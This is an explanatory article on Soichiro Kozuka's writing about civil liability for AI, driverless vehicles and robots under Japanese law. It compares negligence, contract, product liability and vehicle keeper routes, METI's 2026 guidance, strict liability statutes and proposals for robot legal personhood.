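# Soichiro Kozuka on civil liability for AI and autonomous systems under Japanese law

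## Kozuka's work and the Japanese liability rules behind it

Soichiro Kozuka, who signs his English articles Souichirou Kozuka, is a professor of law at Gakushuin University in Tokyo. He specialises in commercial and corporate law and in maritime, air and space law, and takes a comparative approach, according to *Professor Souichirou Kozuka*, a short biography on the European Corporate Governance Institute's site. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' membership roster (2025) lists him, as of March 2025, as a member of the Conference toward AI Network Society, the expert body that drafted Japan's guidelines for AI developers in 2017. The Digital Agency's December 2023 decision to set up a panel on social rules for self-driving cars named him as its chair. The panel met six times and issued its report in May 2024. The report is a collective document, so its conclusions are not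 evidence of Kozuka's own views.

Kozuka writes here about civil liability, the law that determines who must pay for harm. Japan has no separate liability statute for AI. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) expects existing rules to cover most cases, because government policy is to combine existing law with non-binding guidelines and to consider new regulation only for risks that businesses cannot be expected to handle voluntarily. METI's *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) also acknowledges that Japanese courts have so far decided few cases on AI and may disagree with its interpretation.

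Kozuka has approached liability from several sides, including space law and corporate governance. These are his main writings on it and on closely related questions, with the subject of each:

- **2017:** "Strict Liability and State Indemnification under Japanese Law" compares the Space Activities Act with the scheme for nuclear damage. Strict liability is liability that does not depend on proof of negligence.
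- **January 2018:** a chapter on civil liability as cars turn into software, in *Jidō unten to hō* ("Automated Driving and the Law", 2018), a collection edited by the law professor Tomotaka Fujita.
- **2018:** "Self-regulation Induced by the State in Japan" deals with rules that industry adopts at the government's prompting.
- **2018:** *Japan's Response to New Technologies* asks why the draft AI guidelines of 2017 are non-binding and steer clear of liability.
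- **2019:** *AI no jidai to hō* ("Law in the Age of AI") is a book of 235 pages for the publisher Iwanami.
- **2019:** "A Governance Framework for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence" compares Japanese and European initiatives.
- **2020:** a paper with Makiko Shigeta concerns the civil liability of companies that remove space debris.
- **2021:** one article takes up the cybersecurity of self-driving cars and the legal problems it raises, and another how businesses put AI principles into practice through corporate governance.

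The full text of *Japan's Response to New Technologies* is free on its journal's website. The National Institute of Informatics' record of Kozuka's research grants, *Kozuka Souichirou*, lists the 2019 article and the 2021 article on AI principles as open access.

### One accident, four routes to compensation

Suppose a delivery company sends a driverless van out with nobody on board. The van swerves onto the pavement, breaks a pedestrian's leg and smashes a shop front. The company bought the van from a dealer. One firm built it and another wrote the driving software. The van runs at Level 4, which means the system does all the driving within set conditions, while a Level 5 system would do so everywhere.

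Japanese law offers four main routes to compensation. They differ in whom the victim can sue and how much the victim must prove.

| Route | Who is liable | What the claimant must prove | What the defendant must prove to escape | Property damage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence (Civil Code, Article 709) | Whoever was at fault | Intent or negligence, infringement of a right or protected interest, damage, causation | Nothing: the burden is the claimant's | Yes |
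| Breach of contract (Civil Code, Article 415) | The other party to the contract | The contract, the failure to perform it, the resulting loss | That the failure had a cause not attributable to the defendant | Yes |
| Product liability (Product Liability Act, Articles 2 to 4) | The maker, the importer, or a firm that put its name on the product as maker | A defect, damage, causation | That nobody could have discovered the defect at the time of delivery | Yes, unless the product damaged only itself |
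| Vehicle keeper liability (Automobile Liability Security Act, Article 3) | The vehicle keeper | That the defendant is the keeper, and that the car's operation caused death or injury | Three conditions, all of them | No |

### Negligence

Article 709 is the general rule of Japanese tort law, which provides compensation for harm whether or not the parties have a contract. Anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's right or legally protected interest must compensate the resulting damage. The article covers both bodily injury and damage to a shop front, so both victims can use it.

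In METI's formulation, a person is negligent if they could have foreseen the damage and breached a duty to avoid it; a careless state of mind is not enough. The care required depends on the size of the risk, the importance of the interest at stake and what a reasonable person in that occupation would do. The claimant must also prove causation by showing that the harm would not have happened without the negligent act and that such acts usually lead to that kind of harm.

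In an ordinary crash, the victims would look first to the driver and then to the driver's employer, who is liable for employees under Article 715. METI points out that Japanese courts have handled forklift accidents this way, but the approach doesn't work when software makes the driving decisions, because there is no driver to blame. Masahiro Kurita (2020), a professor of civil law at Nagoya University, reaches much the same conclusion about passengers at Level 4 and above, because they can neither foresee nor prevent the harm. He allows for a possible exception in an obvious emergency, such as a fire on board, if the car has something like a stop button and the passenger has a duty to press it.

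With no driver or passenger to hold liable, one option is for the victims to pursue the delivery company. The panel's *Report of the Subworking Group on Social Rules for Self-Driving Cars in the AI Era* (2024) explains that a business running vehicles without a driver needs a permit from the prefectural public safety commission. It must keep to the operating plan it filed and post a supervisor in the vehicle or at a remote monitoring site. If the company departed from its plan, or the supervisor ignored an alarm, the victims could base their claim on that conduct. Otherwise they can accuse the builder or the software firm of careless design, but Kurita considers this difficult and expensive for a victim to prove. Where the wrongs of several parties jointly cause the damage, Article 719 makes each of them liable for all of it.

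This is harsh on victims, partly by design. Kurita traces the fault principle to the wish to protect freedom of action, which means that people and firms who have done nothing wrong should not have to pay merely because their conduct led to harm. As a result, a victim who cannot prove fault gets nothing, even if the defendant was at fault.

### Breach of contract

Under Article 415 of the Civil Code, a party to a contract can claim damages when the other party does not perform as agreed. The claimant must prove the contract, the failure to perform and the loss. Since a reform took effect in April 2020, the article has expressly required the defendant to prove that the failure came from a cause not attributable to the defendant, judged by the contract and by common sense in the trade. Property damage is recoverable in the same way as any other loss.

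None of this helps the pedestrian or the shopkeeper, who have no contract with anyone involved. According to the EU-Japan Centre's guide to Japanese product liability, a claim against the seller of a defective product requires a direct contract between the seller and the injured party. The delivery company has such a contract with the dealer, and Kurita expects disputes of this kind to depend on whether the seller explained the vehicle properly. METI mostly leaves contracts aside because so much depends on their terms. The parties can also agree to extend, limit or waive tort liability between themselves, but a waiver between the company and the dealer would not bind the pedestrian.

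The company's liability changes if the victim is its employee. In one of METI's hypothetical cases, a 300-kilogram warehouse robot hits an employee of the logistics firm using it. The firm may be liable for breaching its duty to keep employees safe, as well as for negligence.

### Product liability

Under the Product Liability Act of 1994, the victim has to prove a defect rather than negligence. Most claims depend on two definitions in Article 2. The English version published by Japanese Law Translation, *Product Liability Act* (1994), defines products as "movables which are manufactured or processed". A defect is a lack of the safety that the product should normally have, given its characteristics, how people can be expected to use it, when the maker delivered it and other relevant circumstances.

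Kurita sorts defects into three kinds, and the van could have any of them. It has a manufacturing defect if a factory worker fitted a brake part wrongly, a design defect if every van of the model fails to recognise pedestrians in low sun, and a defect in its instructions and warnings if the builder never told the company that the system cannot handle snow.

Under Article 3, the builder is liable if the defect harmed someone's life, body or property. So is an importer or a firm that put its name on the van as the maker, but not a dealer who only sold it. The software firm is not liable under Article 3 either, because software by itself is not a movable. METI and Kurita agree on this, and both treat a vehicle containing the software as a product. The builder is therefore liable to the victims for a fault in code that another firm wrote, and has to recover the money from that firm afterwards.

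Under Article 4, the builder is not liable if it proves that the state of scientific or technical knowledge when it delivered the van did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge of the time, so a builder cannot escape liability by showing that its own engineers were unaware of the problem. Kurita finds hardly any cases in which the defence has applied. A second defence protects suppliers of components. The maker of a sensor is not liable if the defect arose because it followed the vehicle builder's design instructions, provided that it was not negligent.

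The shopkeeper can also claim under the Act, because it covers damage to property. It excludes only damage confined to the product itself. If the van had burnt out in its depot and damaged nothing else, the company would have had to rely on its contract with the dealer instead.

### Vehicle keeper liability

The pedestrian has a much easier route. Article 3 of the 1955 Automobile Liability Security Act makes the vehicle keeper liable when the operation of a car kills or injures someone. The keeper is the person who puts the car into operation for their own benefit (*unkō kyōyōsha*), usually the owner. The Act covers only motor vehicles, so victims of any other machine must rely on the other routes.

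Japanese courts ask who controlled the car's operation and who benefited from it, and according to Kurita, control matters far more. They also interpret control broadly. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2008, a man drove his father's car to a bar with a friend and drank until he passed out. The friend took the keys, put him in the car, drove off and hit another vehicle. The court treated the father as the keeper during that drive, even though he did not know the friend, because the drive could be seen as within what he had tolerated.

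Once the pedestrian has shown that the company is the keeper and that the van's operation broke the leg, the burden shifts. The company escapes only if it proves all of the following:

1. Neither the keeper nor the driver failed to take care in operating the car.
2. The victim, or a third party other than the driver, acted intentionally or negligently.
3. The car had no structural defect and no malfunction.

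The third condition is difficult for the company to meet when a van has swerved by itself. The pedestrian would have to prove a defect in a claim against the builder, but in a claim against the company, the company must prove there was none. This burden is why the panel's report describes keeper liability as strict in practice, even though the law provides a defence. Kurita also thinks the three conditions are extremely hard to prove, and gives an accident caused by an outside hacker as an example of a case that might satisfy them.

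A study group at the transport ministry recommended in 2018 that keeper liability should continue to apply up to Level 4. Kozuka summarised its conclusion that year as "some modifications to, but not a radical restructuring of," the existing scheme. Fujita sees no difficulty in saying that a company controls a van that drives itself, because whoever uses an automated system to make a car travel is in control of it. Kurita doubts that the rule can be justified in the long run. An owner can choose and supervise a human driver but not the driving system, and the same flaw exists in every car that runs the software, so strict liability would fall on whichever owner happened to have the car in which it came to light. For the transition, while driverless and ordinary cars share the roads, he too regards keeping the owner liable as the realistic course.

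The shopkeeper cannot claim under Article 3, which covers only harm to "life or body". To recover the cost of the shop front, the shopkeeper must use the first or third route and prove that somebody was negligent or that the van was defective. That means finding out why the van swerved, which the pedestrian does not have to do to be compensated.

Every vehicle keeper must carry compulsory insurance, which pays only for death and injury. Most also buy voluntary insurance, which can cover the insured's liability for property damage. An insurer that has paid a victim may seek reimbursement from the manufacturer if the vehicle was defective.

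## Defect and foreseeability when a product runs on software

The views described below come from a talk Kozuka gave in February 2020 to a working group of the government's Regulatory Reform Promotion Council. The Cabinet Office (2020) published the minutes. The views are not drawn from his 2019 book or from his chapter on cars turning into software in Fujita's 2018 collection. Yuhikaku's list of contents shows that chapter between one on sharing liability among several parties and one on insurance, but doesn't summarize its argument.

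Kozuka told the group that trade is moving from goods to services, but that the law is much better suited to goods. Every law student learns the contract of sale, and product liability deals with accidents, but no equivalent law exists for defective services. He joked that his students could not sue him over a sloppy lecture as they could over a faulty product. He said this is because goods must meet a fairly clear safety standard, while the parties to a service decide in the transaction itself what the service is.

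With this shift, Kozuka notes in his slides, ownership is no longer central to a service contract, and a person who acquires a device does not acquire its service history. A delivery company can own its driverless van and still depend on a software firm to keep it driving safely. It also becomes less clear who has the relevant expertise. The law can assume that a manufacturer understands its product, but a doctor who uses diagnostic AI is an expert in medicine and may know very little about AI. Kozuka wanted clearer rules on who should prevent misdiagnosis in such cases.

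When a member of the group asked which parts of civil law needed rethinking, Kozuka named product liability, though he called it a small issue compared with the growing power of computer code over people's rights. He thought the law should make reasonably clear how product liability applies to programs that change often and to software that learns, because waiting for the first accident, and then for case law to build up, would leave businesses with too much uncertainty. He took no position on whether Japan should have a statute on defective services.

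### Software on its own

The van's victims can use the Product Liability Act only because the driving software was part of a vehicle. A route planner or chatbot used through a website has no manufacturer who would be liable under the Act, so a victim would have to prove that someone was negligent.

Whether software counts as part of a product can be unclear. In one of METI's hypothetical cases, a warehouse robot has a language model that diagnoses its faults. The battery overheats, and the robot issues an alarm that forbids charging. The model diagnoses a temporary sensor fault and advises a worker to disable the safeguard, and the battery catches fire and burns the operator's goods. Even if the model ran on a remote server, METI would treat it as part of the robot, because the manufacturer supplies the two as one system and the advice appears on the robot's screen.

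Japanese courts have heard a few claims about built-in software. Yamada, Komori and colleagues (2026), in *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, describe two, both of which the claimants lost. In 2004 a court blamed an aircraft crash on the pilot's poor understanding of the autopilot, rejecting the argument that the system's design let it counteract the pilot's manual inputs. In 2018 a driver followed a car navigation system into a narrow road, where overhanging trees scratched the car. The Fukushima District Court held that the driver should have judged the road independently, since no navigation system can have current information on every road and this one carried warnings to that effect. Yamada and colleagues infer that courts have stressed the user's judgement and read product liability narrowly. They doubt that this will last, because AI has become much better and people rely on it much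 more. Reasoning based on the user's judgement is also hard to apply to a van with nobody on board.

### Updates after delivery

Suppose the van was safe when it left the factory, but an update six months later made it brake too late. The Act's test is whether a product was safe at delivery. Hara and Kobayashi (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, conclude that it is difficult to hold the maker liable under the Act here. They report that lawyers are instead considering an ordinary negligence claim against whoever carried out the update.

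Courts have used negligence to fill this kind of gap before. Yamada and colleagues cite a case in which third parties modified gas water heaters after delivery, causing a series of deaths, and the court held the manufacturer liable in tort. Hara and Kobayashi describe what appears to be the same case, reporting that the Tokyo District Court ruled in December 2012 that a manufacturer should have warned owners to stop using its product and inspected and recalled it immediately. A manufacturer therefore has duties after delivery, but the victim has to prove that it breached them.

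METI's study group disagreed about whether the Act could reach a faulty update after all:

- **A latent cause at delivery.** On one view, the update matters only if the product already had a problem at delivery that made an update necessary. This keeps to the Civil Code's idea of delivery as the handing over of a thing. It would not help the victim of an update that merely added a feature.
- **Delivery again with each update.** On another view, if everyone expected updates from the start, a court can take account of everything up to the latest one. The maker has in effect delivered the robot's internal workings anew. This helps victims but stretches the word "delivery".

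Someone in the group went further and suggested treating delivery as continuous for as long as the customer uses the robot. A maker that failed to issue an update for a known safety problem would then be liable without proof of negligence. Makers that kept their software up to date could still use the defence that nobody could have discovered a problem at the time.

In slides from February 2024, Fujita lists as unsettled the question of whether a car acquires a "structural defect" if its owner has not installed an available update by a certain date. The answer would matter a great deal to a vehicle keeper, who must prove the absence of such a defect to escape liability.

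### Foreseeing what a learning system will do

Tarō Suizu (2022), introducing a law journal's special feature on AI and the Civil Code, attributes the difficulty to autonomy. A system trained on huge amounts of data is usually described as making its own decisions, whereas the Code's principles are built around people and their actions.

This affects negligence claims most, because they depend on whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. The developer of a driving system knows that it will sometimes misread a scene, but cannot predict which one. If a court requires the developer to have foreseen the particular mistake, hardly any developer will be negligent. If foreseeing that mistakes will happen is enough, every developer meets that test, and the dispute is then over how much the developer should have done to address them. The law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, writing for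 Chambers, expects courts to decide foreseeability case by case, according to what the AI does and how risky it is.

Hatsuru Morita (2017), who analyses law from an economic standpoint, starts from the premise that nobody can build a perfect AI. Accidents will often have causes on both the developer's side and the user's, so the care that both take matters.

METI gives some weight to the government's voluntary AI Guidelines for Business. If a firm has analysed its risks as the guidelines recommend and an unusual, hard-to-predict danger still emerges, that analysis counts as evidence that the firm could not have foreseen the harm. A firm that took reasonable precautions against the risks it identified is also less likely to have breached its duty. However, whether a firm followed the guidelines does not by itself determine whether it was negligent.

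### Dividing the loss by contract

Businesses can reduce this uncertainty between themselves by agreeing in advance who will bear which losses. METI illustrates the limits of this with the example of a carrier that plans its deliveries using another company's AI. The system sends a lorry down a narrow, badly surfaced road. The driver hesitates but goes ahead because the schedule is tight, and the lorry runs off the road, damaging a customer's goods.

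The carrier will probably have to compensate its customer. It can recover the money from the AI developer only if their contract allows it, and one opinion in the study group was that such contracts usually limit the developer's liability to cases of intent or gross negligence. The carrier would then normally bear the loss itself.

The customer never agreed to that limit and can sue the AI company directly in tort, as could a pedestrian hit by the lorry. But each would have to prove that the AI company was negligent. METI thinks they are unlikely to succeed, because the company had told the carrier that drivers must check the road for themselves.

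### A program that is safer than people but not always

In most of the cases so far, the software was recognisably at fault. Fujita's slides, presented to the Digital Agency panel that Kozuka chaired, consider a harder case, in which the program works exactly as specified and the owner has maintained the car and installed every update. No program can prevent all accidents, so an accident alone does not show that the program is unsafe. Fujita assumes that the program must be at least as safe as an average human driver. But what if it is much safer overall and still, in rare cases, causes an accident that a human would have avoided?

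In a hypothetical example, human drivers would cause 100 accidents and the program causes 20 over the same journeys. Human drivers would also have had 18 of those 20 but avoided the other 2. The program therefore prevents 82 of the 100 human accidents and adds 2 new ones.

One way to test for a defect is to ask whether a human who drove as the program did in a single accident would have been negligent. The program may then be defective in the 2 extra accidents, but this test gives no ground for finding a defect in the other 18. Its advantage is that courts already reason this way about drivers. Fujita objects that vehicle keepers, who are entitled to rely on the program, would in effect have to guarantee everything it does. He fears that this would discourage people, especially private owners, from using automated cars. The result also seems odd because every car of the model runs the same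 program, and finding a defect would cast doubt on a whole fleet that causes a fifth as many accidents as human drivers.

The alternative is to judge the program as a whole, before any accident, and ask whether it is significantly safer than human drivers. With these numbers it passes, and none of the 20 accidents shows a defect. This is closer to how regulators assess vehicles for approval. The objection is that the 2 victims could have sued a human driver for negligence, but now may have nobody to sue. Fujita doubts that the public would readily accept this. He thinks the approach would probably require legislation, perhaps with state compensation for such victims.

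Judging the whole program also complicates proof of causation. If the program caused 120 accidents where humans would have caused 100, it would fail the test, but a victim might still have to show that a sufficiently safe program would have prevented their accident. Fujita leaves that question open.

On the original figures, judging the single accident seems more attractive. It compensates the 2 people whom the change to automation has made worse off, which looks like a modest burden given 80 fewer accidents. The balance would change if a human would have avoided most of the program's remaining accidents. Fujita sees a similar problem in the Product Liability Act. Courts applying the Act judge a product as of delivery, but he does not think this requires them to judge the program as a whole.

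### How METI applies the existing law

METI's guidance of April 2026 provides some of the clarity that Kozuka had asked for six years earlier. Kozuka is not among the ten members on METI's roster for the study group behind the guidance, which lists Tadashi Otsuka of Waseda University as chair.

The guidance distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces a person's judgement. Users of assistive AI owe the same care as they would without it. METI's examples include the lorry driver and a lawyer who relies on precedents a chatbot invented. The developer must mainly explain what the system can and cannot do, but may also need to design against risks that users cannot easily spot.

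For AI that replaces judgement, METI draws on two Supreme Court cases about cash machines. In 1993 the court held that a bank could rely on its disclaimer when an unauthorised person withdrew money with a genuine card and the correct PIN, unless there were exceptional circumstances such as poor management of PINs. In 2003 it added that the bank must have taken care to prevent unauthorised withdrawals as far as possible when installing and managing the system as a whole. Nobody at the bank decides on each withdrawal, so the court looked at how the bank had set up and run the machines.

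METI would treat users of AI in the same way. They must build a suitable process around the system and keep its risks low in operation, but they need not catch every mistake. This applies only if the AI brings benefits that would be hard to achieve with a human in the loop and, for now, generally works at least as accurately and safely as a reasonable person doing the same job. Once such systems are common, the best of them may become the standard. This approach makes foreseeability easier to handle, because a court can ask whether the user properly managed a known rate of error rather than whether anyone foresaw the particular error. However, METI accepts that the cash machine cases, which were about payments to the wrong person, are not tort precedents.

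METI's case of the warehouse robot that hits an employee shows how it would look for a defect. The robot moves at walking pace with up to half a tonne of cargo, and METI considers three versions of the accident:

| What went wrong | Would a human forklift driver have avoided it? | Is the robot defective? | Is the warehouse operator at fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bug made the robot underestimate its stopping distance | Possibly | Probably | Probably not |
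| The operator ignored instructions to clean the sensors | Hard to compare | Unlikely, if the robot could detect the problem and warn of it | Possibly |
| The employee was carrying a stepladder, which the image recognition failed to identify as a person, and suddenly stepped in front of the robot | Probably not | Unlikely | Possibly, for not suspending the robots during the disruption |

METI considers both tests that Fujita compares but treats neither as decisive, because statistics on robots of this kind are scarce and a forklift is only a rough comparison. METI relies mainly on whether a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the accident. In the first version, a fall in the warehouse's accident rate since the robots arrived would count in the maker's favour, but probably not enough to outweigh the failure of a basic safety function.

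In Fujita's 2 extra accidents, the program works as designed and a human would have done better. None of these collisions fits that description, but the battery fire is closer. If the maker offered the diagnostic AI as a replacement for a technician, METI would compare its advice with what an ordinary technician would have done, and expects the advice to fall short. That amounts to judging the single accident. If the maker offered the AI only as an aid and explained its limits, the bad advice alone would not be a design defect. Either way, the robot may be defective simply because it let a worker switch off the safeguard.

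An agreement between a robot's maker and a warehouse operator can also influence whether the robot counts as defective, although it cannot waive the claim of an injured employee who had no part in it. METI would have courts respect a design that the two parties agreed on after assessing the risks, and would not expect the maker to have used a far more expensive alternative. METI warns against applying this analysis to every robot. Machines that operate in open spaces, among children and elderly people, may have to meet a more general standard of safety, and a van on a public street is much more like those machines than like a warehouse robot.

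### The European alternative

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which took effect in December 2024, changed the definition of a product to include software. Member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law. According to Yamada and colleagues, the directive also covers software developers and defects that arise after a product reaches the market. Under such a rule, the van's victims could bring a product liability claim against the firm that wrote the driving software, and a faulty update could be covered even if it was released after the van reached the market.

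In slides from 2020, Kozuka noted that Europe planned to deal with liability separately from its ethical principles for AI, while Japan showed little interest in liability rules. Yamada and colleagues see no clear sign yet of whether Japan will follow Europe on software or later defects, but they expect the debate over software to become more active.

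## Whether AI and robots need liability rules of their own

Under the clearer product liability rules that Kozuka asked for in 2020, a victim would still have to prove a defect. A legislature could go further and impose strict liability, making the developer or operator of an AI system pay for any harm the system causes. In *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, Kozuka presents strict liability as one way to win public consent. People accept a new technology more readily if there is a norm against its harmful use, and some European countries have occasionally used strict liability for that purpose. Japan has seldom done so, although German law has influenced much of its private law.

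Kozuka names the Mining Act and the nuclear damage Act as rare exceptions. The pollution laws, he writes, were a response to damage that was already widespread, and the Space Activities Act of 2016 was aimed more at state indemnification, a government promise to cover launch companies' losses so that they can compete abroad. Given this history, he is not surprised that the Japanese initiatives on AI did not propose strict liability.

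### Japan's strict liability statutes

Kozuka gives a longer list in *Strict Liability and State Indemnification under Japanese Law* (2017). He explains that strict liability in the narrow sense arises simply because damage has occurred, so the Product Liability Act does not qualify. He groups mining, coal washing, cars and nuclear power together as dangerous but useful activities, and says strict liability was thought necessary to make them acceptable to society. The argument from public consent therefore has a precedent in Japan.

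Cars are the most important case in deciding whether AI and robots need their own liability rules. Kozuka calls the 1955 Act on automobile liability "something close to strict liability", so driverless vehicles already come under such a rule.

The statutes differ a good deal, as his comparison shows:

| Activity | Damage covered | Can the defendant escape or pay less? | Is only one party liable? |
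|---|---|---|---|
| Mining (strict liability since 1939) and coal washing (1958) | Any | No exemption, but courts can weigh natural disasters and the victim's conduct | No |
| Cars (1955) | Death and injury | Yes, by proving three conditions | No |
| Nuclear power (1961) | Any nuclear damage | Exempt after an extraordinary natural disaster or social unrest; courts can weigh a victim's gross negligence | Yes |
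| Air pollution (1968) and water pollution (1970) | Death and injury | No exemption, but courts can weigh natural disasters | No |
| Space launches and satellites (2016) | Death, injury and property damage, on the ground or to aircraft in flight | No exemption, but courts can weigh natural disasters | Yes for rocket debris, no for satellite debris |

A proposal for strict AI liability would have to settle each of these points. For example, a rule modelled on the Space Activities Act would cover the damage to the shop front, which the car Act does not cover.

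Lawmakers also have to choose how a liability rule treats the victim's own conduct. The Diet, Japan's parliament, removed provisions on this from the two pollution bills, and the drafters of the Space Activities Act also left it out. Kozuka questions the latter omission because pilots and sailors can avoid harm by staying out of areas where rocket parts are likely to fall. He thinks courts could arguably still apply the Civil Code's general rule on contributory negligence. The same question would arise if a robot injured a worker who stepped in front of it.

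### Channelling, insurance and state indemnity

Suppose part of a rocket falls on a fishing port. Under the Space Activities Act, compensation works like this:

1. The launch operator alone is liable. Lawyers call this channelling. The port's victims cannot sue the firm that made a faulty valve or the owner of the satellite on board.
2. The operator's insurer covers the loss up to an amount set by the government. A licensed operator must carry this insurance.
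3. If the operator has an indemnity agreement with the government, the state covers losses that the policy excludes and losses above the insured amount.

In theory the operator must pay anything beyond the state's limit, but Kozuka expects the government to set the amounts high enough that the operator runs no real risk of losing money. The state may, however, refuse to make an agreement with a new company that has no track record.

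The nuclear scheme also has channelling and compulsory insurance, but above the insured amount the law provides only for government "assistance". Nobody knew what this meant until the Fukushima disaster of 2011. The plant's operator, TEPCO, had 120 billion yen of cover, but estimates of the damage exceeded 8 trillion yen. The exemption for extraordinary disasters was not applied, even though nobody had imagined an earthquake and tsunami on that scale. The government set up a corporation to compensate victims on TEPCO's behalf, rather than paying the excess from its own budget. Power companies contribute to the corporation, which must gradually repay the money it draws from the state, an arrangement Kozuka regards as a long-term loan.

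He attributes the difference to competition. The United States began to indemnify its launch companies in 1988, and France put a similar guarantee into law in 2008, so Japan had to match them if it wanted a launch industry. Nuclear operators dominate their local markets and have no foreign rivals. He considers the launch indemnity in effect a subsidy. Channelling serves the same purpose, because small suppliers don't have to fear being sued and satellite owners avoid the trouble of an inquiry.

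Kozuka draws no lesson for AI from this, and the 2017 article does not mention AI. Channelling would still help both victims in the van example, because they could claim from the delivery company without working out whose mistake made the van swerve. But the software firm, which is best placed to correct the code, would no longer risk being sued by the victims. His explanation also gives a reason for caution. AI developers compete internationally, as launch companies do, so a government might offer them indemnities to attract business and treat compensating victims as secondary.

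### Why the draft guidelines avoid liability

The draft AI guidelines of 2017 set out nine principles for developers, including transparency, controllability, safety and accountability. Kozuka calls them state-induced self-regulation, by which he means non-binding rules that the government prompts and industry is expected to follow. Japan sometimes uses such rules to fill in the details of a statute, or to commit an industry to one interpretation of it. There was no statute for AI yet, and in such cases the government turns to self-regulation when it fears that early legislation could stifle a technology but still wants the public to trust the technology.

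The drafters gave no explicit reason for avoiding binding rules, but Kozuka infers one from their reference to how fast AI was developing. He also points to the informality of the Conference toward AI Network Society, administered by a policy research institute within the communications ministry. A proposal to change the law would have needed a formal council, or at least a study group set up by a ministry official. The Conference could discuss self-driving cars and medicine, which other ministries also oversee, but the transport ministry's own study group examined liability for the cars.

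The guidelines mention "risk" several times but carefully avoid liability because, according to Kozuka, the drafters did not want to prejudge the legal standard that would apply after an accident. They did not entirely succeed. The principles of controllability and safety call on developers to verify and validate their systems in advance, and Kozuka notes that a lawyer may see possible liability where a developer neglects to do so. The drafters also wanted safety, security and privacy built into the design of AI systems, but said nothing about enforcement, such as what should happen to a developer who leaves them out.

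Kozuka explains this policy without endorsing it. He calls the guidelines unhelpful on enforcement, and two years later he told the government's working group that businesses needed more certainty about product liability. He is more supportive of voluntary principles as a guide to how companies should behave. In a talk during the pandemic, which Steffek and Sumida (2025) published in *Corporate Governance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that companies should adopt Japan's AI principles and require their suppliers to follow them. He said contracts could allow on-site inspections and termination for non-compliance, and customers might pay a little more for products that respect the principles. He did not discuss who should compensate accident victims.

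### Explaining a system and answering for its results

Under the principle of transparency, developers should make an AI system's judgements explainable, and under the principle of accountability, they should give users information about the system. Kozuka thinks this emphasis was probably well meant, but he sees a danger that it could imply that the developer only has to explain how the system works, and that the user, now presumably aware of the risks, must bear all of them.

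Kozuka rejects that conclusion, arguing that accountability is more than a duty to explain. Depending on the circumstances, a provider may have to take responsibility for results whether or not it explained the system. He cites *Black's Law Dictionary*, which defines "accountable" as "responsible; answerable". Part of the confusion may come from translation. The Japanese guidelines use *setsumei sekinin*, which literally means a responsibility to explain but is also the usual Japanese word for accountability. The English version translates it as "explainability", which Kozuka calls an artificial and strange word.

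Suppose the software firm tells the delivery company, accurately, that its system will misread a scene once in every million journeys and that nobody can predict which one. The company now knows about the risk but can do little about it except keep the van off the road, and the pedestrian was told nothing. An explanation is a much stronger reason for shifting the loss when the user can act on it, as in METI's example of the lorry driver who was supposed to check the road, than when the system has taken over the decision.

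In *Corporate governance for the responsible use of AI*, an undated post for the European Corporate Governance Institute, Kozuka writes that a perfect explanation of an AI's decisions would mean turning a huge number of parameters into something people could read, which would defeat much of the purpose of using AI. A company's management therefore has to decide how much to explain and how closely people should supervise the system. He refers to Singapore's framework, which bases the degree of human control on how likely the AI is to make a wrong decision and how severe the resulting harm would be. He still expects the company to take accountability for the AI's decisions.

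In a talk during the pandemic, Kozuka discussed a song that the public broadcaster NHK had produced with AI in 2019, in the voice of Misora Hibari, a pop star who had died thirty years earlier. A well-known artist called it blasphemy. NHK had reportedly consulted the singer's son, members of her fan club and a lyricist who had written for her, and all of them had agreed to the result. Kozuka objected that if everyone decides together, nobody has really taken responsibility. He was talking about who makes decisions within an organisation, not who pays damages, but a victim also has an easier case against someone who clearly made the decision.

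### The guidelines as a safe harbour

If the government wanted only voluntary rules, it could have left industry to write them, much as a group of academics and industry leaders had already done with the Asilomar AI Principles. Because every Japanese principle is addressed to developers, Kozuka suggests that the aim may have been to give them a safe harbour, meaning conduct that protects those who follow it from blame or liability, wholly or in part. He does not claim that compliance would fully exempt developers from liability, but it might show that they were not acting from a bad motive.

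A safe harbour for systems used worldwide should also be the same everywhere. Kozuka connects this with Japan's unusual effort to lead the international debate. Sanae Takaichi, then communications minister, presented a draft to the G7 in April 2016, and two members of the Conference presented the guidelines at a symposium co-sponsored by the OECD in October 2017.

This protection may be limited in court, because the guidelines do not bind judges and a good motive is not a defense to a claim based on negligence or a defect.

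Good faith could matter more between businesses. Where a contract limits an AI developer's liability to cases of intent or gross negligence, a developer who had followed the guidelines could more easily deny both. The guidelines could also work against a developer who had skipped the validation they recommend.

Even a safe harbour that worked perfectly would not compensate victims. The Space Activities Act also relieves a business of its losses, far more thoroughly, but under that Act the insurer and the state compensate people hit by debris. The draft guidelines came with no insurance or fund. If they had shielded the van's developer from a negligence claim, the shopkeeper would have borne the loss unless another defendant was liable. Kozuka does not make this comparison, but it suggests that reassuring developers may not be enough to build the public trust that the guidelines were meant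 to create.

### Robots as legal persons

Kozuka contrasts the guidelines with a European Parliament committee's draft report on "Robo-laws", which sought binding rules. The report, finalized in 2017, became best known for the suggestion that robots might one day have their own legal status as "electronic persons" that would make good any damage they caused. The legal philosopher Visa Kurki quotes the report in the 2019 book chapter *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*.

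Under such a rule, the pedestrian could sue the van itself. The van owns nothing, so the claim would be worthless unless somebody had set money aside or bought insurance for it. The rule is attractive because it would give a victim one defendant even if no human was at fault, but channelling liability to an existing company that can pay already does that.

In Japan too, the roboticist Minoru Asada of Osaka University led a publicly funded project on "legal electronic personality" for AI from October 2017 to March 2021. Takehiro Ohya, a professor at Keio University, considers legal personhood for artificial general intelligence in an article whose title translates as "AGI, Society and Humanity". He distinguishes personhood that a being deserves because of what it is from personhood that the law grants because doing so is useful. A status created to pay for damage would be the second kind,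 so nobody would have to show that a robot has a mind. Ohya also asks whether networked AI can be divided into individuals. This is a practical problem for liability because a thousand vans may run the same program, and a victim would need to know which "person" to sue.

Kozuka takes no position on legal personality in his 2017 and 2018 articles or in his post on corporate governance. In his 2019 comparison of Japanese and European initiatives, he asks the broader question of whether such efforts need global harmonisation. METI notes that in October 2020 the European Parliament recommended applying the Product Liability Directive to AI, a much more conventional approach than giving robots legal status.

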